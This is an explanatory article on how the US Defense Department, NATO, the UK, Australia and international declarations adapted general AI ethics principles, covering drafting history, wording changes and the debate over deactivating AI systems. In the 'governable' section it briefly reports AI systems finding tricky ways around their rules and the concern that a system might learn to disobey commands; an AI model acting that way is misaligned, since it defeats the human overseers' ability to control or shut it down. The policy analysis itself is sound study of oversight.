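# How general AI principles are reinterpreted by armed forces, intelligence agencies and police

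## General AI principles and why security institutions adopted them

An AI principle is a short general statement of how people should build or use artificial intelligence, such as "AI should be transparent", without a procedure for carrying it out. A principle set is a list of such statements that one body has formally adopted. From about 2016, governments, companies, universities and campaign groups published dozens of these sets, most of which call for transparency, fairness, accountability, safety and some form of human oversight. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police forces took up the subject a few years later. They kept much of the vocabulary, replaced some words, and gave others a meaning that suits organisations which keep secrets and may use force. This raises the questions of what the words mean once such an organisation has adopted them, and whether adopting them changes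 what its staff do.

### The OECD principles

The best-known general AI principles are in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member states, most of them wealthy democracies. The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the text in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than fifty experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society had helped prepare it. A month after its adoption, G20 leaders welcomed their own AI principles, drawn from the OECD text. The Council revised its definition of an AI system in 2023 and made wider changes in May 2024, partly to take account of generative AI. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, have endorsed the principles.

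The five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; respect for law, human rights and democracy, which also covers fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Under transparency, whoever builds or runs a system should give plain information, "where feasible and useful", so that the people it affects can understand its output and the people it harms can challenge that output. This information is therefore meant for people outside the organisation. Human control has no heading of its own but appears under the second principle, as a "capacity for human agency and oversight", and under safety, where people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Accountability includes traceability, which means keeping records of data, processes and decisions so that someone can later examine an output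 and answer questions about it.

The phrase "appropriate to the context" occurs three times in the five principles, which never mention armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. A defence ministry can interpret the phrase broadly. For a classified operation, it could judge that very little information is appropriate and still claim to follow the principle.

### Agreement on words

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 documents setting out AI principles, 88% of them published after 2016, to see how much they had in common. They sorted the contents under eleven headings and counted the documents in which each appeared. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the avoidance of harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Only these five appeared in at least half the documents, and none of the eleven appeared in all of them.

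The documents agreed less than these counts suggest. A document was scored for transparency if it mentioned explainability, interpretability, communication or disclosure, so the figure of 73 covers several related terms. Jobin and colleagues read the passages closely and found that the documents diverged on how to interpret each principle, why it mattered, which issues and actors it concerned, and how to put it into practice. Various documents called on organisations to disclose different things, including source code, the use of data, the limitations of a system and the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, whereas companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Some texts held developers responsible, while others named designers, institutions or the whole industry, and a few disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be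 accountable. Some aims also conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data. The survey found no settled view on which principle should prevail in such a conflict, or on who should enforce any of them.

None of the documents in the survey came from an armed force, an intelligence agency or a police force. Human control was not among the survey's eleven headings. The closest was freedom and autonomy, which appeared in 34 documents and mostly concerned the choices of users and citizens. A separate mapping project at Harvard did give human control of technology its own heading.

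The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the US Department of Defense (DoD), cited the survey in 2019 while drafting AI principles for the American military. (DoD has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Board took the disagreement about content as a sign of possible "terminological bandwagoning", cultural relativism "or even mere self-interest".

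### Why security institutions wanted principles

A dispute inside Google is part of the background. In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that the company was working on Project Maven, a DoD programme that used machine learning to identify vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and adopt an enforceable policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints the letter in full. Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that once Google had delivered it, the military could easily use it to assist in those tasks. They were not reassured that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part,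 and they warned that the contract would damage Google's ability "to compete for talent".

The New York Times reported that more than 3,100 employees signed, and Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen resigned in May. Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI principles of its own, in which it promised to stay out of weapons work and out of any surveillance that broke international norms.

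The Defense Innovation Board's chapter on why DoD needed principles does not mention Maven. It describes a problem older than the protest: DoD's ties with universities and commercial firms had "faltered over the last thirty years". Much of the innovation in computing since the early 1980s had come from outside the traditional defence industry, and the intellectual property, data and skilled people that AI requires were now in private hands. The Board concluded that DoD had to be open about its values and its funding if it wanted those firms and researchers to work with it. The protest may still have contributed, since the Board's fifteen-month study ended in October 2019 and so began in mid-2018, shortly after the letter. But Maven is best read as a vivid example of a dependence on outside firms and researchers that DoD's advisers already had reason to worry about. Congress also gave a senior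 DoD official the duty of developing ethical and legal policies for AI in the defence authorisation act for 2019, and the Board described its work as support for that mandate.

The Defense Innovation Board also considered allies. Officials from partner countries sat in the informal working group that helped the Board, and the Board wanted the United States to shape international norms on military AI before authoritarian states did. It thought these norms were still largely unformed, so early choices by a large military could influence them. That may help explain why DoD wanted its own text when a general one already existed. In *AI Principles*, the shorter report containing its recommendations, the Board wrote that many existing sets of principles had raised more questions than they answered about the limits of AI use.

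The last reason is that DoD's own personnel need to trust AI systems. A commander who does not trust a system will not use it, or will use it badly. The Board therefore treated confidence inside DoD, like public trust, as a condition for adopting AI effectively. Operators, commanders and legal advisers would need to understand how a system worked and how it might fail. On this view, ethics supports military effectiveness, and the Board rejected as false the idea that ethics is a late-stage constraint on innovation.

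Many of these reasons are reasons to use more AI. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that it had not designed its principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities", and that they should enable systems that serve DoD's mission. This is a strange promise to make about ethical limits. But the Board also wrote that DoD should not use a system whose full deployment might lead to unintended harmful outcomes, and enforcing that rule would restrict capabilities considerably. The five principles it proposed (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) can be read either as supporting wider use of AI or as limiting it.

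If DoD adopted principles partly to win the cooperation of reluctant engineers, that motive has since weakened. In 2026 Google agreed to let DoD use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". About a thousand people signed a letter of protest, but the company's leadership held its position. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that current and former staff attribute their loss of influence to layoffs, cost-cutting and tighter control of internal communication.

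### Who adopted principles, and when

The Board found in 2019 that no other military had published an approach to the ethical design and use of AI. Within four years, several defence, intelligence and police bodies had adopted sets of AI principles.

| Date | Body | Principle set |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | US Department of Defense | AI Ethical Principles |
| July 2020 | US intelligence community | Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics |
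| October 2021 | NATO | Principles of Responsible Use |
| June 2022 | UK Ministry of Defence | Ethical principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* |
| 2023 | UK National Police Chiefs' Council | Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing |

### The ladder of authority

How binding a principle is depends on the kind of document that contains it and on who has the authority to rewrite, cancel or waive that document. The same wording can be an aspiration in one document and an order in another. DoD provides the clearest example of this range.

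A statement of principles alone is the weakest form of commitment. The OECD classes its recommendations as political commitments that are not legally binding, though governments are expected to do their best to follow them. The issuer of such a statement can change it without outside approval. Google, for example, removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website in February 2025. The Board's list initially had even less standing, because the Board only advises and DoD alone decided what to do with the list.

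A memorandum is a signed order from a senior official to subordinates. It takes effect quickly, and the same official or a successor can replace it just as quickly. For example, the Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January 2026 as a memorandum from the Secretary, Pete Hegseth. In it he redefined "Responsible AI", DoD's name for putting its ethical principles into practice, and ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line.

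Directives and instructions, which DoD calls issuances, are harder to change. Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), an office that wants to publish one must circulate a draft, consult other offices (always including the Inspector General) and obtain a legal review. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary sets policy in directives, according to a 2016 Department of Defense summary of the rules. Senior officials approve new issuances in their own fields and cancel obsolete ones. A temporary form, the directive-type memorandum, lapses unless someone extends it. These procedures slow change and give objectors a chance to speak, which is why the Board's first recommendation was to put the principles into formal policy, so that they would last. But the same rules allow the Secretary to make policy by memorandum outside this process.

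Guidance that never becomes an issuance is weaker still. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes the Air Force's guidebook on buying AI as the most structured process available to programme managers in any of the services, but individual offices follow it inconsistently because it is not an instruction.

Hegseth's memorandum also provided for a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The board can therefore set aside any requirement that rests on DoD's authority alone, whether it appears in a memorandum, a guidebook or a formal instruction. Courtney describes it as a reactive body that deals with obstacles case by case, so a waiver exempts one project and leaves the rule in place for others, though the most urgent projects may be the ones exempted.

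That power does not extend to statutes. Only Congress can amend or repeal an act, and officials can waive its requirements only where the act allows it. But a statute may still leave officials discretion. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress told DoD to set up a team to assess AI models under a framework that includes "principles for the ethical use of AI". DoD must therefore have principles, but it can largely choose what they contain.

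A contract clause binds only the buyer and the supplier, and changing it ordinarily takes the agreement of both. It is the only means by which a company can make its own principles binding on an army, and whether it does so depends on the wording. Google's 2026 agreement states that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this creates no enforceable duty. Hegseth's memorandum gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every DoD contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a clause can no longer use its own principles to limit the customer, leaving only the limits already set by law.

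## How the US military reworded the general principles in 2019 and 2020

### Who wrote the draft

DoD asked the Defense Innovation Board for a set of AI principles in July 2018. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the Board and had been executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, passed the task to its science and technology subcommittee. The subcommittee wrote the principles with Heather Roff, an outside expert who had published on human control of autonomous weapons.

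The Defense Innovation Board consulted widely before it started writing. About 25 DoD organisations sent representatives to a working group that met monthly from August 2018. In early 2019 the Board held closed discussions with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Members of the public could also address it at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but a federal government shutdown forced it to cancel the public session at Harvard. The Board says more than 100 experts contributed and the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. The participants included Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, an arms adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that opposes lethal autonomous weapons.

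More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials took part in a session to "cross-examine" the draft principles, and they pointed out operational problems that the draft might cause. The Defense Innovation Board then refined its recommendations so that they would not compromise "mission effectiveness". It also tested the principles in a tabletop exercise and in a classified session against current intelligence about how AI might be used in war. Some outside specialists reviewed the document before publication, but most of the critics had spoken before the principles were drafted.

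### The law of war as the foundation

The Board surveyed other bodies' AI principles but did not derive its own from them. It started from obligations that DoD already had: the Constitution, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces, treaties, the values of the military services and, above all, the law of war. This is the body of international law that regulates armed conflict. It rests on five principles:

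- Military necessity permits the measures needed to defeat an enemy quickly and efficiently, unless the law forbids them.
- Humanity forbids suffering and destruction that serve no legitimate military purpose.
- Proportionality forbids unreasonable or excessive action, even where some action is justified.
- Distinction obliges forces to tell combatants from civilians, and military targets from protected objects.
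- Honour demands a certain amount of fairness and mutual respect between opponents.

These rules mostly apply regardless of the technology used. The Defense Innovation Board gave the example that the rules on bombing also apply to a cyber attack that does the same physical damage as a bomb. The rules bind people, not machines. A weapon that selects its own targets does not have to judge whether an attack is lawful, any more than a mine does, but a person must not use it if they expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians. The user may also have to take more precautions as weapons become more autonomous, such as monitoring the weapon or having it deactivate itself after a set time. Software that helps a commander decide is lawful, as aerial reconnaissance is, provided the commander decides in good faith on the information available.

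An armed force cannot adopt the common principle of avoiding harm as it stands, because it exists partly to inflict harm and the law of war allows it to do so within limits. The Board's draft therefore called on DoD to avoid "unintended" bias and "unintended harm or disruption", and left intended harm to the law of war.

Outside combat, the Board had much less existing guidance to build on. It noted that DoD had no formal ethics framework for activities such as logistics, personnel management and intelligence gathering, and relied on its general values instead. The new principles therefore filled a larger gap in these activities than in combat.

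### From "fair" to "equitable"

The Board acknowledged that AI researchers usually speak of fairness, but it rejected that word for its second principle because DoD has a mantra that fights should not be fair. DoD seeks an unfair advantage over any adversary, partly because this may deter the adversary from starting a fight. The Board added that the principle might apply more to non-combat systems than to combat ones, since DoD already intends to harm adversaries when that is legal and ethical.

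The Board kept the idea of fairness, and went on using the word "fairness" in its own explanation. The mantra would have been a weak reason for dropping the idea, because "fair" has two meanings here. In a fair fight the opponents are evenly matched, while a fair AI system does not put people at a disadvantage for reasons such as race or sex. An army can seek overwhelming superiority and still make sure that its image-recognition software does not mistake members of one ethnic group for combatants more often than members of other groups. The Board probably chose "equitable" because soldiers would have found "fair" hard to take seriously.

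However, the content of the principle became narrower, covering only unintended bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons". The Board reasoned that some bias, in the technical sense of giving certain factors more weight than others, is useful. It wanted systems "appropriately biased" towards hitting enemy combatants and sparing civilians.

The Board's examples of harmful bias came from civilian life. In 2016 a judge ruled that Idaho's automated formula for allocating disability benefits arbitrarily deprived people of their property rights. The state had not published the formula, which relied on flawed data and produced disproportionate results for different groups. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruitment model that favoured men, apparently because most of the applications in its training data came from men. The Board saw a similar danger in using old personnel records to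 choose whom to promote. It also feared that superiors might treat people who had done nothing wrong unfairly because of a prediction. Its remedies included checking the source of data, protecting personal information and giving personnel a way to dispute an evaluation.

Michael Klare, an arms control specialist who took part in the Board's discussions, understood the principle differently. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) presented it as a response to concerns about bias in target identification, which protesting Google employees had raised. But the Board's explanation barely touches on that problem. Its one passage about targeting concerns bias that DoD wants, and doesn't discuss how a system might misidentify some groups of civilians more often than others, even though biased software could do the most damage to those people.

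### From transparency to traceability

The OECD's transparency principle is for the people an AI system affects, whereas the Board's third principle was meant to help DoD's own "technical experts" understand its AI systems. The Board kept the word "transparent", but only to describe the methods that those experts should be able to examine.

The Defense Innovation Board envisaged developers giving design documents and data sources to "the appropriate DoD stakeholder". They could use datasheets, standard forms that record how a dataset was collected, what it contains, which uses suit it and when to stop using it. Once a system was in the field, DoD could log who used it and for what purpose. It could also periodically test the system on hypothetical cases for bias or declining performance as conditions changed. A careful auditor inside DoD could learn a good deal from such records.

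They would do little for anyone outside DoD. The people in Idaho who lost benefits needed to see the formula themselves, and they would have been no better off if the state's engineers had fully understood it. The Board's proposal to let personnel dispute evaluations implies that DoD would tell them something about how it reached those evaluations, but the proposal appears in the explanation of "equitable" and not in any of the five principles.

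The Board said it chose "traceable" to align with the OECD, but this is only partly right. The OECD's 2019 text called for traceability under the principle of robustness, security and safety (the 2024 revision moved it to accountability), but it also had a separate transparency principle with a different audience, which the Board left out. Secrecy probably mattered more, although the Board did not give it as a reason for this choice. Elsewhere in the same document, the Board listed classified work among the things that set DoD apart from a commercial company, since disclosure could do "grave damage to national security".

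Privacy, another common theme of the general principles, did not get its own heading either. The Board discussed it as one aspect of being equitable and accepted that DoD personnel could expect less privacy than other people.

### Human responsibility

The first principle, "responsible", is closest to the general idea of human control. The Board took its key phrase, "appropriate levels of judgment", from DoD's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons and extended it to all uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* notes that the Board did not try to make the phrase more precise.

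The Board regarded AI systems as tools with no legal or moral agency, so responsibility always falls on people. The officials who design, buy and test a system are responsible for that work, and the Board wanted them to agree with contractors on who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. During hostilities, commanders and operators are responsible for their decisions. Afterwards, military justice can punish individuals, and international law attributes wrongful acts by the armed forces to the United States.

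The Board drew on theories of consent to explain when a commander can fairly bear this responsibility. The decision to use a system must be voluntary, intentional and informed, so a commander needs training and adequate information about how the system behaves. The first principle therefore depends on the third, because nobody can make an informed decision to use a system that nobody in DoD understands.

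### When principles conflict

The Defense Innovation Board warned in the prologue to its supporting document that "some principles may override others" depending on context, and that the principles would apply differently to different uses. It did not rank them or name an official to decide between them. Jobin and colleagues had found the same gap in the general principles, but it matters more in a military, where commanders often have to decide quickly and in secret.

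The Board's own document contains likely conflicts between its principles and military effectiveness, and a commander under pressure would have good reason to choose effectiveness. Reliable systems behave predictably within a defined field of use, but the Board observed that a military AI system may do better against an enemy by being unpredictable. Detailed records help with traceability, but a small device at the front may not have room to store them.

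To deal with differences in risk, the Board recommended that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which then led DoD's adoption of AI, classify uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risks. DoD could then quickly adopt mature technology for low-risk tasks and examine everything else more carefully. The classification would have helped officials decide how much care to take, but not which principle should give way when two conflicted. Brookings considered the proposal one of the Board's most thoughtful recommendations.

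### The dispute over an off switch

The Board's members argued most about the fifth principle, "governable". They met at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019 to vote on the text. The draft called for an ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that showed unintended behaviour. CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* quotes Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the Board, as having seen AI systems find "very tricky ways around the rules" he had set them. According to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Defense Innovation Board Unveils AI Ethics Principles For the Pentagon* (2019), Hillis asked for an explicit off switch that a person could press, and the members agreed to add words about "human disengagement".

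The objection concerned speed. Brookings reports that the discussion seemed to centre on whether systems would have to be slow enough for people to intervene, which in many cases would defeat their purpose. The ability described in the Board's published text is for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", so a system that can only shut itself down would comply. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the principles passed with all members in favour and that technical difficulties made the deliberation challenging.

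The Board explained its wording in a footnote to the supporting document. It had considered whether DoD should be able to disable any AI system completely. But DoD already has weapons without AI that nobody can recall after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". The Board also thought it reasonable to worry that a system might learn to disobey commands, and it chose its wording as a compromise between the two concerns.

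Klare reports that the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, had asked for human control over all weapon systems and automatic deactivation of any autonomous system that loses contact with its operators. The Board accepted automatic deactivation, but for unintended behaviour instead of lost contact, so a drone that lost contact and kept operating as designed would not have to shut down.

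### From the draft to the adopted text

Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, adopted the principles on 21 February 2020 (Department of Defense, 2021), and DoD announced them three days later. DoD kept the five headings from the Defense Innovation Board's draft but rewrote every sentence beneath them, although GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* described the list as "just about identical" to the Board's. The table compares the draft with the text in the official announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

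| Principle | October 2019 draft | February 2020 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | "should" | "will" | Stronger |
| Responsible | "Human beings" | "DoD personnel" | Mixed: clearer, but may leave out contractors |
| Responsible | "judgment" | "judgment and care" | Slightly stronger |
| Responsible | "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "development, deployment, and use" | Weaker |
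| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" | "minimize unintended bias" | Weaker, but more realistic |
| Equitable | Bias that would "cause harm to persons" | No mention of harm or persons | Mixed |
| Equitable | "combat or non-combat AI systems" | "AI capabilities" | Drafting |
| Traceable | An "engineering discipline" that is "sufficiently advanced" | Capabilities "developed and deployed" so that staff understand them | Stronger |
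| Traceable | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" | Mixed |
| Reliable | "domain of use" | "uses" | Slightly weaker, or drafting |
| Reliable | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" | Weaker |
| Reliable | "tested and assured" | "subject to testing and assurance" | Probably drafting |
| Governable | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" | Broader but vaguer |
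| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" | Less explicit |
| Governable | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" | Slightly weaker, or drafting |

DoD did not explain the changes in its announcement, so their purpose can only be inferred. The change from "should" to "will" turned advice into a commitment, though only in a statement of principles. It looks like the biggest improvement, but it partly reflects who was writing, since an advisory board can only recommend, while a department describing its own conduct naturally writes "will".

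The most serious loss is the word "outcomes", which the Board had listed separately from use. Responsibility for using a system arguably includes responsibility for the results, but the difference matters when a system does something that nobody chose or foresaw. Comments to the Board from the Australian National University (ANU) explain why responsibility for outcomes matters even for systems that are usually right: no system is perfect, and people who know they will be blamed for mistakes have a reason to prevent them. The deletion did not cancel anyone's duties under the law of war, but it removed the plainest statement that someone at DoD must answer for what an AI system does.

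DoD replaced the Board's word "robustness" with "effectiveness". A robust system keeps working when conditions are unfamiliar or an enemy tampers with its inputs. An effective system does its job, but it can be effective in every test and still fail badly on an unusual image. The Board had mentioned image classifiers that confuse a turtle with a rifle. DoD may have assumed that a weapon that fails under enemy interference is not effective, and its testers could reasonably interpret the word that way, but the text does not require them to.

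Two changes made the "equitable" principle broader but weaker. Without the reference to harm, it covers any unintended bias, including bias that only wastes money, but it no longer identifies people as the ones it protects. Replacing "avoid" with "minimize" made it less demanding, though the new wording may be more honest, since the Board had conceded that every AI system contains some bias because of the choices its designers make.

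DoD improved the traceable principle. The draft required only that the engineering discipline as a whole be good enough, which DoD could achieve even if a particular system had no proper documentation. The adopted version applies to the capabilities themselves. "Relevant personnel" can also include the commanders, operators and lawyers who, in the Board's own view, needed to understand these systems. However, DoD decides who is relevant, and nobody outside DoD counts as personnel.

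The adopted version of "governable" is close to the wording that the Board had amended at Georgetown. It drops both the explicit human switch that Hillis wanted and the explicit permission to rely on an automated one. This changed little in practice, because the Board's "or" had never required a human switch. But the text now gives less support to anyone who wants to insist on one.

Some of the other differences probably mean nothing, because DoD's own versions of the adopted text differ slightly. The announcement has "design procedure", while *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a Department of Defense news story from the same week, has "design procedures". The 2021 memorandum omits a couple of small words from the same sentence. Officials who copied the text this loosely probably did not debate the difference between "systems" and "capabilities".

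DoD kept the word "appropriate" in both "appropriate levels of judgment" and "appropriate understanding". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare and whom the Board had consulted, said that the word was open to many interpretations and that she feared the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* also reports the reply of Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the director of JAIC. He said that the principles were intentionally broad because specific restrictions could become outdated and limit what soldiers could do. That is a good reason not to write particular technologies into a principle, but it is not a reason to leave open who decides what is appropriate, since DoD could have named an official without restricting any technology.

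## Defence principles in other countries and in international declarations

NATO and the United Kingdom adopted defence principles within two and a half years of DoD doing so, and Australia followed later. The four sets cover much the same subjects, and from 2023 governments tried to extend this agreement beyond Western allies. The agreement appears much stronger in the documents' headings than in the text beneath them.

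### NATO, the United Kingdom and Australia

NATO included six Principles of Responsible Use in its first AI strategy in October 2021. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO drew them from its members' existing approaches and presents them as a baseline to help allied forces work together. A law-journal note, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), calls them "substantially similar" to DoD's. Only lawfulness has no counterpart among DoD's five headings.

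In July 2024 NATO revised its AI strategy but kept all six principles. It promised assessment templates, review processes and testing facilities for applying them. It also called for the alliance to use generative AI and similar technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that NATO had released only a summary with few details.

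The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) has five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry wrote them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months. A panel of officials, officers, academics and people from industry and civil society also advised on them, but it had no decision-making power and took no part in policy on autonomous weapons or AI safety. Like the Defense Innovation Board, the ministry wanted its approach to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. It argued that not using AI might even be unethical where using it would lead to a more ethical outcome. More detailed directives followed in 2024 in the publication JSP 936, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

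The DoD principles have no equivalent of human-centricity, which requires the ministry to assess how a system affects people. The ministry's explanation extends respect to the "targets of military action", an unusual group to include among the people AI should benefit. The ministry also says it will take account of military necessity, so the principle does not protect a lawful target from attack.

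Australia started with a method instead of principles. In 2019 its defence science organisation and air force helped run a workshop in Canberra for 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants posted short hypotheses about ethical AI on an online platform, added evidence for or against them, and voted. The organisers sorted the results into five "facets": responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants thought existing principles could contradict one another and needed a clear method behind them. It therefore offers a checklist, a risk matrix and, for larger projects with serious ethical risks, a legal and ethical plan that the contractor would have to write. The report does not represent the government's position.

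The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) adopted five principles, along with requirements to obey the law and to match controls to risk. It doesn't mention the workshop's checklist or matrix, but it gives each AI capability an "Accountable Officer" and requires staff to document the handover whenever that officer changes. The policy covers two defence intelligence organisations, but the Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts communications, has its own framework.

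| Body and date | Human responsibility | Openness or explainability | Bias | Lawfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for development, deployment and use | "Relevant personnel" have an "appropriate understanding" | "Minimize unintended bias" | No separate principle; existing law is the foundation |
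| NATO, 2021 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care"; "clear human responsibility shall apply" | Applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent" | "Minimise any unintended bias" | First principle: national and international law, "as applicable" |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Clear responsibility, "accountability for their outcomes" and defined means of human control | Systems are "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | "Proactively mitigate" the risk of "unexpected or unintended biases or harms" | No separate principle; existing law is the foundation |
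| Australia, 2025 | "Informed judgement and care"; outcomes are "attributable to an identifiable Defence official" | The relationship between inputs and outputs is "traceable" | Design allows staff to detect, correct and mitigate "unintended bias" that they could reasonably anticipate | A separate requirement, placed before the principles |

### What the four sets agree on

The DoD, NATO, British and Australian principles all make people responsible for AI, but they differ on what those people answer for. DoD deleted "outcomes" from the Defense Innovation Board's draft, but the British and Australian texts include it. The Australian wording would help an investigator most, because it requires an identifiable official. DoD and NATO also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves, which the British and Australian principles do not mention. The British text instead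 requires "clearly defined means" of human control and lets the amount of control depend on context.

None of the sets of defence principles promises, in the wording of a principle, the information that the OECD wanted people affected by an AI system to receive. The UK Ministry of Defence comes closest, saying in its explanation that understanding must also extend to suppliers, allied forces and civilians. But it considers "absolute transparency" neither desirable nor practicable, and promises only as much openness as national security allows. Since the ministry judges what national security allows, a civilian could not use this promise to demand information about a particular system.

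All four principles on bias cover only unintended bias because, as the Defense Innovation Board argued, some bias is useful. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) adds the example of an army that might deliberately build a preference into its promotion software because it needs more air defence specialists or linguists. Steene advises DoD on autonomous weapons policy, and Jenks advises the US Army's chief lawyer on the law of war. Limiting the principles to unintended bias is reasonable, but it also excludes unfair bias that an institution chose deliberately, which only the law or another principle can address.

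The frequent references to law make agreement easier, since governments are promising to do what they must already do. The British and NATO texts both state that their principles do not change existing obligations. Repeating an obligation can still be useful, because engineers and buyers who never read a treaty may read a list of principles. But where existing law is vague or leaves a choice to commanders, a principle of lawfulness adds no guidance.

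### States outside this group

It is hard to establish how common such texts are elsewhere. In *Towards Responsible AI in Defence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Anand and Deng (2023) searched for AI principles in 193 states and found them in 26, none in Africa. Only the United States and the United Kingdom had principles specifically for defence. For the others, they counted national principles that did not exclude defence, so the results could include governments that never considered their armies when writing them. They left Russia out of the comparison because its code of ethics excludes military uses.

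Impartiality appeared in the principles of 25 of the 26 states, explainability in 21, and human oversight, judgement or control in 19. These counts exaggerate the agreement, as did those by Jobin and colleagues. Anand and Deng deliberately used "lowest common denominator" definitions, and they grouped oversight, judgement and control together, although the choice between those words is one of the main disputes over military AI. Only nine states had a principle against developing AI to harm or deceive people, a principle that few armed forces could accept without exceptions.

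The documents that Anand and Deng list for China, India and Israel are general ones, such as China's governance principles for "new generation" AI and India's approach document on responsible AI. These countries may still have military rules, since desk research can miss texts that governments keep secret or publish only in their own languages, as Anand and Deng acknowledge. They also missed at least one public set of defence principles. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, reports that Singapore's defence ministry established four preliminary principles in 2021.

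### The US-led Political Declaration

In February 2023, the US State Department presented the American approach to other governments in The Hague, in a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version contained twelve practices, and a November version contained ten measures. The declaration is not legally binding, but states that endorse it agree to carry out the measures and to release "appropriate information" about how they do so.

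Several measures are more concrete than DoD's principles. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure or misuse could have serious consequences. Personnel should receive training to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Systems should have well-defined uses, and states should test them throughout their service. States should also check that critical safety features still work in systems that continue to learn.

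The declaration also calls for methods, data sources and documentation to be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Steene, who helped to develop the text, and Jenks explain that it does not require anyone outside a state's defence establishment to be able to understand or audit this material. The declaration thus invited other governments to endorse, as a norm, the choice DoD had made when it adopted "traceable".

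Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that the number of endorsing states grew from 32 at the start of November 2023 to 47 by the middle of the month. It had reached 54 by March 2024, when endorsing states held their first full meeting and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The U.S. State Department's (2023) list from November 2023 included Japan, Singapore, Libya and Malawi as well as many NATO members. India, Israel and Russia were not on the list, and China did not endorse the declaration.

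The United States opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, and campaigners for one disliked the declaration. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the treaty effort. That criticism is fair if the declaration takes the place of a treaty, but the declaration may still lead a state that would never sign a treaty to improve its testing and training.

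### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), also in February 2023. The first, in The Hague, ended with a *Call to Action* (REAIM, 2023) that consists mostly of acknowledgements and invitations. Its clearest commitment is to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when using AI. It also invites states to write national principles.

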